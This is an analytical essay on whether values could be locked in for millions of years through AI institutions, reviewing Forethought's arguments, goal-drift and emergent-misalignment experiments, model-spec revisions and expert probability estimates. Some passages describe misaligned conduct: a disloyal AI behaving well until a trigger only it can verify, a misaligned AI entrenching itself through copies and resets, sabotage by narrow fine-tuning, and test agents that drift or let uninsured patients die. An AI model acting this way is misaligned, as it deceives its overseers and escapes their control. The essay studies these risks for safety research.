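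The calculation leaves out hardware ageing. A disk left in a vault for a billion years would lose its magnetism, and no error-correcting code could recover the data, so the scheme needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace machines. The scheme also needs any failures to be independent. Five sites running the same software could all fall to the same attack. Forethought names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about outside threats, because one hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

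Trammell also doubted that a civilisation competing with others could devote 96% of its storage to backups. Finnveden replied that it would need this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. He added that random errors might weaken a civilisation as cancer weakens a body, in which case its rivals would also have reason to prevent them.

Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts the claim about error correction. It cites North Korea as an example of human rule without such error correction. The regime worked hard to keep its ideology intact, but each new leader differed in personality, health and competence. The group also says that nobody has worked explicitly on the error correction of digital minds since *AGI and Lock-in*, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.

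The mathematics of copying is the least disputed part of the argument. A commenter in the forum thread *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable* complains that people credit error correction with "a magical quality" when they expect it to keep a whole AI system stable. The commenter argues that an error-correcting code works on bits, while an AI system's behaviour arises at higher levels. Forethought accepts the main point. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program that runs perfectly can still produce a mind with different values.

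### Change through learning

An AI system that runs a government must keep learning, because the world changes and old rules of thumb stop working. If its goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, the institution could back up the file. In the forum discussion, Jim Buhler pointed out that lock-in would then be the default and need no special institution. Finnveden agreed that this would make most of the paper's treatment of drift unnecessary.

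Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and they shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Forethought suspects that evolution built in some of these shifts because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave such shifts out. But if AI systems store goals in the same scattered way as people, nobody can be sure that a new experience will never alter those goals.

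One difficulty in holding goals fixed is that most of them refer to other things the system knows about, and may change when its understanding of those things changes. A commitment to prevent suffering, for example, depends on what counts as suffering. Suppose the system first understands suffering as a pattern of activity in animal nerves, and later adopts a theory of mind in which nerves play no special part. It then has to decide how to apply the old commitment under the new theory. It might extend its protection to software or withdraw it from insects, and in either case it could believe that it had kept its goal.

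Forethought's answer is to leave the final decision to systems that have learned as little as possible. When a hard case arises, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, tells it only what it needs to judge the case, and follows its decision. How someone presents a case can affect the verdict, so the institution starts several copies and gives each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. The copies then compare conclusions, and if they disagree because of the order of the arguments, the institution knows that something other than its values affected the result.

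Majority voting makes random lapses rare. If each of five copies independently goes wrong 1% of the time, three or more of them go wrong together only about once in 100,000 decisions:

10 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.00001

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. Five copies are still not very reliable over a long enough period. An institution that put one question a day to them would decide about 3,600 questions wrongly in a million years. With fifteen copies, the chance of even one wrong decision in that time is about 1 in 4,500. Most wrong decisions would do no lasting harm, as long as no vote could alter the stored original.

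Everyday work needs systems that do remember what they have learned. For these, Forethought proposes:

- **Frequent resets.** A system that doesn't need long experience goes back to a thoroughly tested state every so often, which leaves it less time to stray.
- **Supervision by less experienced copies.** A researcher might study a subject for years, while copies that spend far less time on it approve each new design. The supervisors need not understand every detail, only enough to stop anything catastrophic.
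- **Repeated tests.** The institution places copies of a system in simulated crises and watches what they do, as developers already do on a small scale with current models.

Supervisors could check a system's values directly, or check only that it intends to do what a central interpreter wants. Forethought expects institutions with complicated goals to prefer the central interpreter, because a loyal system that meets an unfamiliar case will ask for guidance. If every department held its own version of the values, small differences could grow into conflicts. A central interpreter is a single point of failure, but the institution could keep several and make them settle disagreements before anyone acted.

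Tests can miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factor. The system could quickly verify the factors by multiplying them, so it could use them as a signal to rebel. The institution could closely monitor any system that receives such an unprecedented input, or it could read the system's internal computations and look for the plan itself.

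Researchers are currently far from being able to read a large neural network in that way. Forethought roughly guesses that an AI system with human ability could understand 50,000 of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in 50 days. At that rate, understanding a network with 10 trillion parameters would take one such system about 27 million years. The 2 million AI researchers at the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate for one developer could finish in 14 years, and the 200 million at the high end in 50 days. Understanding each part might still not be enough to predict what the whole network would do. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay a great deal could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

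Formation Research proposes resets as a way to end a bad lock-in, since an AI ruler reset to an earlier state would be out of step with the world and might lose control. Resets could either maintain or end a lock-in. An institution that restarts its systems one at a time, while the others monitor the process, stays in control. Outsiders who could force all the systems to restart at once might break that control, but a power with a monopoly on force would be unlikely to let them try. If the systems can feel anything, resetting them and testing them in simulated crises also raises serious ethical problems, which would not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

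### Flaws that every copy shares

Votes and fresh copies protect against errors that differ from one copy to another. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written widely on AI and philosophy, raised a harder case in the forum discussion. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new kind of artificial mind produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new minds are good at something other than producing pleasure. Every copy endorses the change, so none of them catches the error.

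Majority voting does not protect against a flaw that all the copies share. If one argument in 10,000 triggers such a flaw, the majority goes wrong at least that often, however many copies vote. That is ten times the failure rate of five independent copies.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He thinks a civilisation could make its reasoning more reliable by repeating it under varied conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. His best guess is that a competent civilisation that aimed to get things right probably would, if it stayed open-minded and had plenty of time. He is more pessimistic about a civilisation strongly attached to its existing views. But a ruler who wants to lock in particular values is likely to be strongly attached to them, so the argument is least reassuring about the rulers keenest to use these techniques.

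A related problem arises when the values conflict with each other. Forethought gives the example of an institution that aims to stay in power, obey its population, and not interfere with what people believe. If a new technology led people to want a different government, the institution would have to sacrifice one of these aims. Its stored values would be intact, but its behaviour could change greatly, in ways its founders might not have recognised.

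### Halting philosophy and technology

A sufficiently cautious institution could preserve even incoherent values by refusing to hear troublesome arguments and forbidding anyone to examine those values. Forethought suggests that it could train weak AI systems to recognise dangerous arguments and keep them away from everyone else. When it had to make a decision it could not safely think through, it would pick a poor but not disastrous option. In the extreme case, it would stop all philosophy, and then technological and social change too, so that it never faced a question its founders had not considered.

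Dai asked how anyone could build a filter that catches every argument exploiting a flaw when its builders may share that flaw. Finnveden's answer was to be "unreasonably conservative". Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai also doubted that a ruler could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since using a new invention safely often means answering philosophical questions about it. For instance, an institution that designed a new kind of digital worker would have to either decide whether the worker could feel pain or build it without considering the question.

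How much a power loses by stagnating depends on when it stops developing. If it stopped before it could leave Earth, it would give up the resources of every other star and eventually lose everything, since complex life here is likely to die out in 1 to 2 billion years as the sun changes. Dai therefore thought it was not enough to know that lock-in is feasible. If the only way to lock in values destroyed 99% of what the universe could be worth, that would be more important to know than that lock-in is possible. A power that had already invented everything it needed would lose much less, but it would have had to keep its values steady while it was inventing.

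Stagnation would make some of the engineering easier, because if the institution never built better AI, its testers would always be at least as capable as the systems they tested. This is partly why Forethought is especially confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth. But a stagnant Earth does little to support the reply to the washing-out objection, because in Tarsney's model even a very low rate of nullifying events adds little value if nobody settles space. Early influence therefore has far less at stake in the kind of lock-in that would be easiest to engineer.

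Openness to argument causes a different problem for altruists. Forethought concedes that all institutions that keep thinking seriously about ethics might converge on similar behaviour, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. If so, early work on their values would change how quickly they converged but not the result. Early influence would then last only in institutions that had stopped considering new arguments, and an altruist who wanted a permanent effect would have to hope for a ruler that had settled on the right values before it stopped.

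### Immortal rulers, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill's essay adds ways to hold values fixed without an institution freezing its AI systems. Rulers might live indefinitely, and they might also design their successors. Children's values usually differ somewhat from their parents', but most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and biotechnology may one day let parents choose some of their children's preferences. Values could then pass from one generation to the next without the usual changes.

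He also expects people to gain the power to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose unshakeable faith, and a partisan could choose irrevocable loyalty to a party. An immortal ruler who had done this could not have a change of heart like Ashoka's.

The same tools could just as easily change values. People who can edit their desires might do so often, out of boredom or curiosity, and a society of such people could change in many directions. Preferences may also be so entangled that nobody can lock one in place without disturbing others. Rulers who stopped their own minds from changing might lose out to rivals who kept adapting.

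How serious these objections are depends on who has the tools. A few people who want permanence are enough if they hold power, because someone who makes a conviction irrevocable cannot go back, while everyone else can still join them later. Karnofsky extends the point to whole societies, where a few years under a government that favours lock-in could fix values permanently. A singleton's ruler would not have to fear more adaptable rivals, but a ruler who edited their own mind badly might still make a fatal mistake.

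### Threats from outside the institution

Forethought thinks the natural risks are small. It cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ruining human civilisation this century. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An institution run by AI should do much better, because diseases would not affect its staff, and nuclear or stored energy would keep it running while dust from an eruption or asteroid impact blocked the sun.

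If AI systems did all its essential work, such an institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons powerful enough to threaten it and from leaving to found rival civilisations in space. Forethought describes an extreme method in which a separate loyal AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent enough computing power for one such system, probably at least as much as a human brain uses. At that price, watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, more than six times current world output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a 300-fold fall, the surveillance would cost about $2.4 trillion a year, or roughly 2% of world output, and a smaller share if AI had made the economy larger. Total surveillance is unaffordable today but might well be affordable after AGI, though Forethought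 doubts that a stable government would need that much surveillance.

Rival powers are harder to deal with. Robin Hanson, whose model of racing colonists showed how competition can strip away ideals, expects values to keep drifting. Karnofsky says the critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, of his argument stressed competition between societies. He thinks advanced technology is much less likely to end this competition than to end ageing, disorder or natural disasters. He adds that the result might at least be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings filling most of the galaxy.

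Finnveden accepts in the forum discussion that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in. He thinks there is a real chance that one power will dominate, and a real chance that a treaty or strong defences will bring stability without a dominant power. He takes these possibilities seriously largely because they sound plausible and he has heard no strong argument for any particular alternative. This case is modest, and the engineering arguments do not strengthen it.

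Space settlement could bring competition back. A message takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way, so distant colonies could not consult a central interpreter. Forethought replies that each expedition could carry a perfectly preserved copy of the founding values and an agreed procedure for settling any differences when colonies met. Even so, some colonies would probably depart from those values. If the galaxy held 100 billion colonies and each had a one in a billion chance of doing so, about 100 would. Their importance would depend on whether they could spread. They could hardly do so if their neighbours had already occupied and fortified every nearby star, but they might if they changed early, at the edge of the expansion, with unoccupied space ahead of them.

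Alien civilisations are the exception Forethought makes to its claims, and the threat it considers most likely to upset an otherwise locked-in future. Aliens might be stronger than any power from Earth at first contact. If defence were much easier than attack, each side could keep its territory and its values. Otherwise the outcome would be unpredictable. Under the models Forethought relies on, the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour aliens, so this threat hardly affects a claim about millions of years. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach, so a power that controlled its own cluster by then would never meet an outsider again.

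### Which parts need a solution to the alignment problem

Engineers already know how to store data, correct errors and keep copies in many places. These techniques do not depend on alignment, the still unsolved problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They would preserve a badly chosen goal as well as a good one.

Turning stored values into action depends on alignment. The AI systems that run the economy, the supervisors that check them and the judges that interpret the founders' wishes must all have the right goals. Voting and resets cannot repair a goal that was wrong from the beginning, because five copies of a misaligned system would agree with one another and each reset would restore the same mistake.

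Forethought argues that lock-in needs only an easy version of alignment. AI of about human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban unsafe AI and then use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. The AI's values could also differ somewhat from the founders', since one imperfect handover to an AI system might distort those values less than many handovers between human generations. Forethought thinks this version of alignment can probably be solved with enough time and investment.

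A power would gain these advantages mostly after becoming dominant. A country or company that became dominant through a software explosion would probably have relied on AI systems far beyond human ability, built in a hurry with rivals a few months behind. If those systems had the wrong goals, the patient work that Forethought describes would come too late. Brain emulations might avoid the need to design goals from nothing, but Forethought expects AGI to arrive first. Copies of a person might also come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness, and their values would drift as people's do.

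A misaligned AI system that had taken control could use the same methods for itself, storing copies in many places, resetting them and letting them vote. It would face an alignment problem of its own only if it wanted to build more capable successors.

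## Experiments on how stable the goals of current AI systems are

Forethought's argument assumes AGI, so tests on today's systems are only indirect evidence about it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, keep the goals they are given.

### Goal drift over long tasks

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a trading program. The developer usually states the agent's goal in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions at the start of the text that the model reads. As the agent works, a record of what happens is added to the same text, so the goal becomes a smaller and smaller part of it. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for cases where an agent departs from its original goal.

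Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. Each simulated step covered a quarter of a year. Emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more successful rivals pushed the agent towards the other goal, but none contained an order to switch.

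The drift score compares an agent's behaviour with and without pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2. The worst possible score is 1. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most on the profit goal. Adding a few sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal, and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

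In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to reducing emissions and sell the stocks that no longer fitted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did this almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and it never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought wrong new ones.

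To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

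*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, a clearer system prompt and ten runs per test. It also had models take over simulations in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. "Thinking" versions of a model write out their reasoning before they act.

| Test | Kept to the assigned goal | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
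| Taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, for 10 more | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash copied the drift; the thinking versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly |
| Returning to the main goal after 32 steps on a temporary one | The GPT-5 and Gemini models, mostly | Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
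| Taking over from GPT-4o mini 10 steps after it should have returned | GPT-5.1 | All the others, in at least some runs |
| New system prompt that reverses the goal after 15 steps | The GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude | Qwen3-235B and standard Claude, which usually carried on with the old goal |

The first row is the best experimental evidence for stability, since the newer models showed practically no drift in a test that earlier models had failed. The rows on takeovers are evidence against stability, because the same models often failed when given a record of an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

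All this drift came from the text the model was reading. The model's parameters stayed the same, so restarting the agent from its original prompt would have erased the drift, as Forethought's proposed resets are meant to do. But an institution would still need its new agents to know what the old ones had done, and handing over the full record could pass on the drift too. Independent checkers would not necessarily catch the problem, since models from different companies failed in the same direction after reading the same record. Forethought's suggestion of telling a fresh copy only what it needs to judge a case therefore looks sensible.

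In the last row, where the goal is reversed, Menon and colleagues count a model as failing if it keeps pursuing the old goal after the system prompt has changed. The founder of an institution might want this behavior if a usurper had rewritten the prompt, but not if the founder had. An institution therefore needs agents that accept some changes to their instructions and ignore others. In a separate test, a message from the user contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Claude consistently obeyed the user. Success on this test was a poor predictor of whether a model would resist drift elsewhere.

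Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages from the administration urged the agents to go by medical need. Most of the recent models kept putting insured patients first for 45 steps, even though this let uninsured patients die. Most also returned to this rule after taking over from an agent that had drifted from it.

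Both teams warn against reading too much into such results. The agents had to choose between two goals, and the right action was usually obvious. Arike and colleagues considered their own simulation too easy to measure drift reliably in the best models of 2025. They also studied only goals given in a prompt, and training may give a model other goals. Some research suggests that models sometimes resist attempts to change values they acquired in training.

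The runs were also very short. Seventy-four simulated quarters represent more than 18 years but probably take a computer hours at most. A few hundred runs are too few to rule out rare failures. An agent that bought the wrong stocks in 1.2% of runs would have about a 1 in 18 chance of never doing so in 240 runs. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure. A dominant institution could probably do that many, but they would only cover situations that its testers had thought of.

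### Changes in broad values after narrow training

An agent that reads a misleading record can start afresh, but one whose parameters have changed can only do so if somebody has kept the old ones. Developers change parameters through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a limited set of examples, often to teach one skill. Fine-tuning a model on examples of one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

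In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can worsen its values more broadly. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the task equally well while keeping better values, but no run that learned the task well did so. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples had a moderate to high overlap with the changes on unrelated test questions, so learning the narrow task and the broader change in values seem to rely partly on the same internal mechanisms.

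This is evidence against the convenient possibility that Buhler raised, in which an AI system stores its goals separately from what it learns. If future systems resemble these models, an institution could not assume that its AI officials kept the same values after learning a new job, and it would have to test them again after each round of training. The damage also varied across test questions, so an examiner who asked the wrong ones might pass a model whose values had changed a great deal.

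Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the fine-tuning, could predict how well it would score on them afterwards. This is more encouraging for anyone who wants stable systems, because if it held for more capable systems, engineers might be able to estimate the side effects of fine-tuning before doing it. Experiments on emergent misalignment set out to produce a bad change, whereas a careful institution would screen its training material and keep the original model. Their results may therefore be more relevant to sabotage, since a disloyal engineer might only need to slip in a narrow set of examples to alter an AI official's values on many subjects.

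### Consistency of stated preferences

Asking whether a model's values last makes sense only if the model has reasonably definite values to begin with. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews the most optimistic evidence, which comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They fitted a single scale of value to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, which makes it possible to calculate how many units of one good the model would trade for another. The fitted values were highly coherent, became more so as models got larger, and converged across models from different developers. On this evidence, coherent values might come with greater ability, without deliberate effort by designers.

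However, a scale fitted to thousands of choices can look tidy even if the individual answers vary. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times, with settings that allow little randomness. The models were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning, but when predicting which emoji goes with a tweet, a partly subjective task, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions. Choosing an emoji is very different from choosing a policy, but these results suggest that models are least consistent when no fact settles the answer, as is often the case with questions of value.

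The figure also allows a rough check on majority voting. If half of the questions get mixed answers, and each run departs from the model's usual answer independently and with the same probability, that probability is about 13%. At least three of five copies would then depart from the usual answer about 1.8% of the time, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the 1% lapse rate in the earlier illustration. Using fifteen copies would reduce the 1.8% to about 0.02%, so voting would still work but would need more copies.

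Voting helps much less if the wording of a question pushes every copy the same way. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models used in place of people to judge what things are worth. Someone who values a mug at $8 and a pen at $3 should choose the mug at $5 over the pen at $1, because the mug leaves them $3 better off and the pen only $2. The paper tests whether a model's answers fit a single set of dollar values, and reports that the results depended on the model and how it was asked.

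The central interpreter in Forethought's scheme would have a similar job. The researchers note that people are inconsistent in similar ways, so a model need only do as well as the people it replaces. They also note that a model could be perfectly self-consistent and still assign values that the people it represents would reject. An institution that tested only for consistency could therefore end up with an interpreter that consistently gave wrong answers.

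The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that five small open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, favoured in short answers to everyday moral dilemmas with those they favoured when they had to argue their case. Each model had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training that aligned the models with human preferences made the two kinds of answer more consistent, but the match still varied with the number of arguments requested. Developers can thus make at least small models more consistent, but the next version of a model may still have different preferences, since its developer may want different ones.

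### Values that developers change on purpose

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised it in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

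The priority of a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec can change quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI added an instruction that agents should limit and disclose the side effects of their actions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, finds that the latest revision moved this rule from the highest level, which nobody can override in conversation, to one that users can override. The practical difference may be small. OpenAI also cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious while removing most of its guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that love of humanity is not a matter of style, but he found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the two versions similar overall.

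A model's written values and its behaviour can also change at different times. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

Anthropic made a larger change in January 2026, when it published a new "constitution" for its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan 2026) reports that the document moved away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. In the introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, the company calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all other guidance consistent with it. The document lists several Claude models as contributors, so existing models have had some part in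 writing the values of later ones. Some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

The models are replaced even faster than the principles that guide them. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which resisted drift best in Menon and colleagues' tests, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, the month their paper appeared. Users' existing conversations continued with newer models, so one model already routinely takes over from another partway through a task outside the laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol entered ChatGPT in July 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire it from chat on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

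An altruist's influence on one model's values therefore lasts at most a year or so, until the model goes out of general use, unless developers carry it over into the next model through their documents, training data or habits. If, for illustration, each revision of such a document dropped 5% of the surviving provisions, and revisions continued at OpenAI's recent pace of three to four a year, about 16% of the original provisions would be left after ten years.

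The replacement of AI models with new versions is weak evidence about whether a dominant institution could hold its values fixed, because AI companies are not trying to do so. They revise their principles in response to users, accidents and competitors, and an institution without rivals would have fewer reasons to. Each replacement is also a chance to remove drift in the old model's goals. Model turnover matters more for the period before any singleton forms, when the effects of early work have to last through repeated revisions.

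The latest Model Spec also instructs models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. If developers succeed in building such systems, the systems' goals will stay the same only as long as their overseers want them to.

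## Expert estimates of the chance of a stable singleton

A few people have published probabilities that bear on whether a stable singleton will exist, most with little or no calculation behind them. The oldest is from Bostrom, who in 2005 called it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. On stability, he wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

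Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes mostly about reducing suffering, puts the chance that "Earth will eventually be controlled by a singleton of some sort" at 72%. The figure comes from a table of his beliefs on his website, Reducing Suffering, and he warns that most of the numbers there are "just quick intuitive guesses". The writer Pablo Stafforini responds to much the same list in *My beliefs, updated* and gives 60%. *My beliefs*, the 2015 list it replaced, apparently gave 70%.

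Jacy Anthis gives 75% for a related claim about AI in *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021), which Anthis still updates. Bryan Caplan quoted his own estimate of 5% for a lasting totalitarian world government on the economics website Econlib (2008). The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance below 1% in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. MacAskill gives no percentage in his Forethought essay but thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI.

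| Source | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2005 | Life from Earth eventually forms a singleton | More likely than not |
| Tomasik, Reducing Suffering | A singleton of some sort eventually controls Earth | 72% |
| Stafforini, after 2015 | The same | 60% |
| Tomasik, Reducing Suffering | A full world government develops before human-level AGI | 25% |
| Stafforini, after 2015 | A world government develops before human-level AGI | 10% |
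| Anthis, 2024 | One superintelligence has no equal for long enough to become more powerful than any single government | 75% |
| Caplan, Econlib, 2008 | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A totalitarian regime dominates at least a substantial part of the world and entrenches itself indefinitely | Below 1% |
| MacAskill, Forethought, 2025 | A global hegemon arises in the decades after AGI | "Reasonably likely" |

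### Why the numbers differ so much

Someone could consistently accept both Tomasik's 72% for a singleton and 80,000 Hours' figure of less than 1%, because the low estimates are for a totalitarian regime that lasts. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, and it could collapse after a century.

These estimates may also leave out some dictatorships that would last. MacAskill points out that a ruler who could design the population to approve of the regime would not need to watch or coerce anyone. Such a regime would hardly count as totalitarian, since 80,000 Hours associates the word with mass violence and intrusive policing, but it might keep its values for longer than a police state could.

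The estimates also cover different time periods. If Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over the millennium, only about half a percentage point falls in any one century. An older version of the 80,000 Hours page reports his figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and calls the true risk much lower. But Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts 1,000 years or more, which is far short of perpetual. If a government had an even chance of lasting 1,000 years and its yearly risk of ending never changed, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

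Caplan's reasons nonetheless resemble those of defenders of the reply to the washing-out objection. In Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state with rivals must expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. Assadi quotes his further point that a world government could stagnate safely, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than avoiding only dangerous changes.

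Anthis's 75% estimate is about how AI development begins. A superintelligence more powerful than any single government might still be weaker than several governments together, and its owners might never try to rule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the system follows, and that the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, that board could become a de facto world government. This argument assumes that alignment is achievable, so the chance that it isn't makes the conclusion less likely.

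Tomasik's and Stafforini's figures suggest that most of their confidence in a singleton comes from AI. If a full world government counts as a singleton, at least 47 of Tomasik's 72 percentage points and 50 of Stafforini's 60 must come from singletons that form after human-level AGI, or in a world that never builds it. Neither list includes an estimate of how long the singleton would last. Stafforini also gives a 40% chance that humans go extinct within millions of years for some reason other than AGI, compared with Tomasik's 5%, so Stafforini might expect some singletons to end that way.

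MacAskill gives only one precise figure, and it covers the future as a whole. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one in three chance that this century settles the outcome completely, or if this century is certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other.

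Neither case requires a singleton. MacAskill also counts space settlement and a permanent balance of power among the possible causes. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover, so those causes must account for more than a sixth of the present variance. He also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Those forecasts cover only when AGI arrives, not whether one power would control it.

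### Tomasik on keeping goals fixed

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik gives no number for the chance of lasting goal preservation. He calls the chance very unclear and leans towards thinking that goal preservation is "pretty hard". He accepts that an agent with definite goals has a strong reason to protect them. For example, an agent that loves books would not want to become one that burns them. He also thinks drifting goals might eventually settle, and compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course, much as MacAskill uses a roulette ball.

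His first doubt is that if future AI is a society of many interacting systems, its goals may come from how those systems affect one another, so there would be no single place to set them permanently. He also points out that software is easier to change than a brain, so AGI might make values drift faster than before unless someone works hard to prevent it.

A system that improves itself could also corrupt its own goals. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, on a system that rewrites itself a billion times without proving that each change preserves its goals. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in a billion chance of corrupting the goals, the system has a 37% chance of keeping them throughout. If the chance per rewrite is 1 in 100 million, the system's chance of keeping its goals falls to about 1 in 22,000. Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove that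 changes to neural networks like today's preserve their goals.

Even if stability comes, Tomasik expects so much drift beforehand that the final values may be almost completely alien to people today. He imagines a mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they will do so forever. He suggests that the growth of compassion over the past few centuries may be just as temporary. He thinks it would be very surprising if, of all the life that has ever existed on Earth, people in this century were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

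That argument is a good reason to start with a low probability, but evidence can outweigh it. If AGI arrives this century and makes stable institutions possible for the first time, people alive now are in an unusual position, and earlier species' lack of lasting influence is much weaker evidence about them. The probability therefore depends heavily on how likely AGI is to arrive soon and to be controllable.

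Tomasik also suggests that early influence could matter even without stability. If the competing values stay fixed, a movement that holds 1% of power now might expect to hold about 1% later, even though nobody can predict who will win. Its work would then still have an expected effect. That effect disappears if the values change, for instance if most of today's values are gone in 1,000 years.

### Assadi's lower bound

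The three conditions that Assadi names for avoiding an evolutionary future, one that competition shapes, give a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the other two)

It is only a lower bound because a condition can hold without preventing an evolutionary future. A world government might never restrain competition, or it might last a million years and then break up, with most of Earth's habitable future still ahead. Assadi offers no figures of his own. He aims to show how confident someone must be to dismiss an evolutionary future. To get the bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, a reader would have to make each about 21%, which means being about 79% sure that each condition will hold even if the ones before it fail.

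The probabilities have to be conditional, and this can change the result a great deal. Suppose a reader gives a world government an even chance. If distrust between states prevents one, it will probably prevent strong coordination too. The second and third probabilities might then be 70% instead of 50%, which would raise the bound from 12.5% to 24.5%. A strong advantage for defenders would have the opposite effect. It might be the reason nobody had conquered the world, so the absence of a world government would make strong defence more likely.

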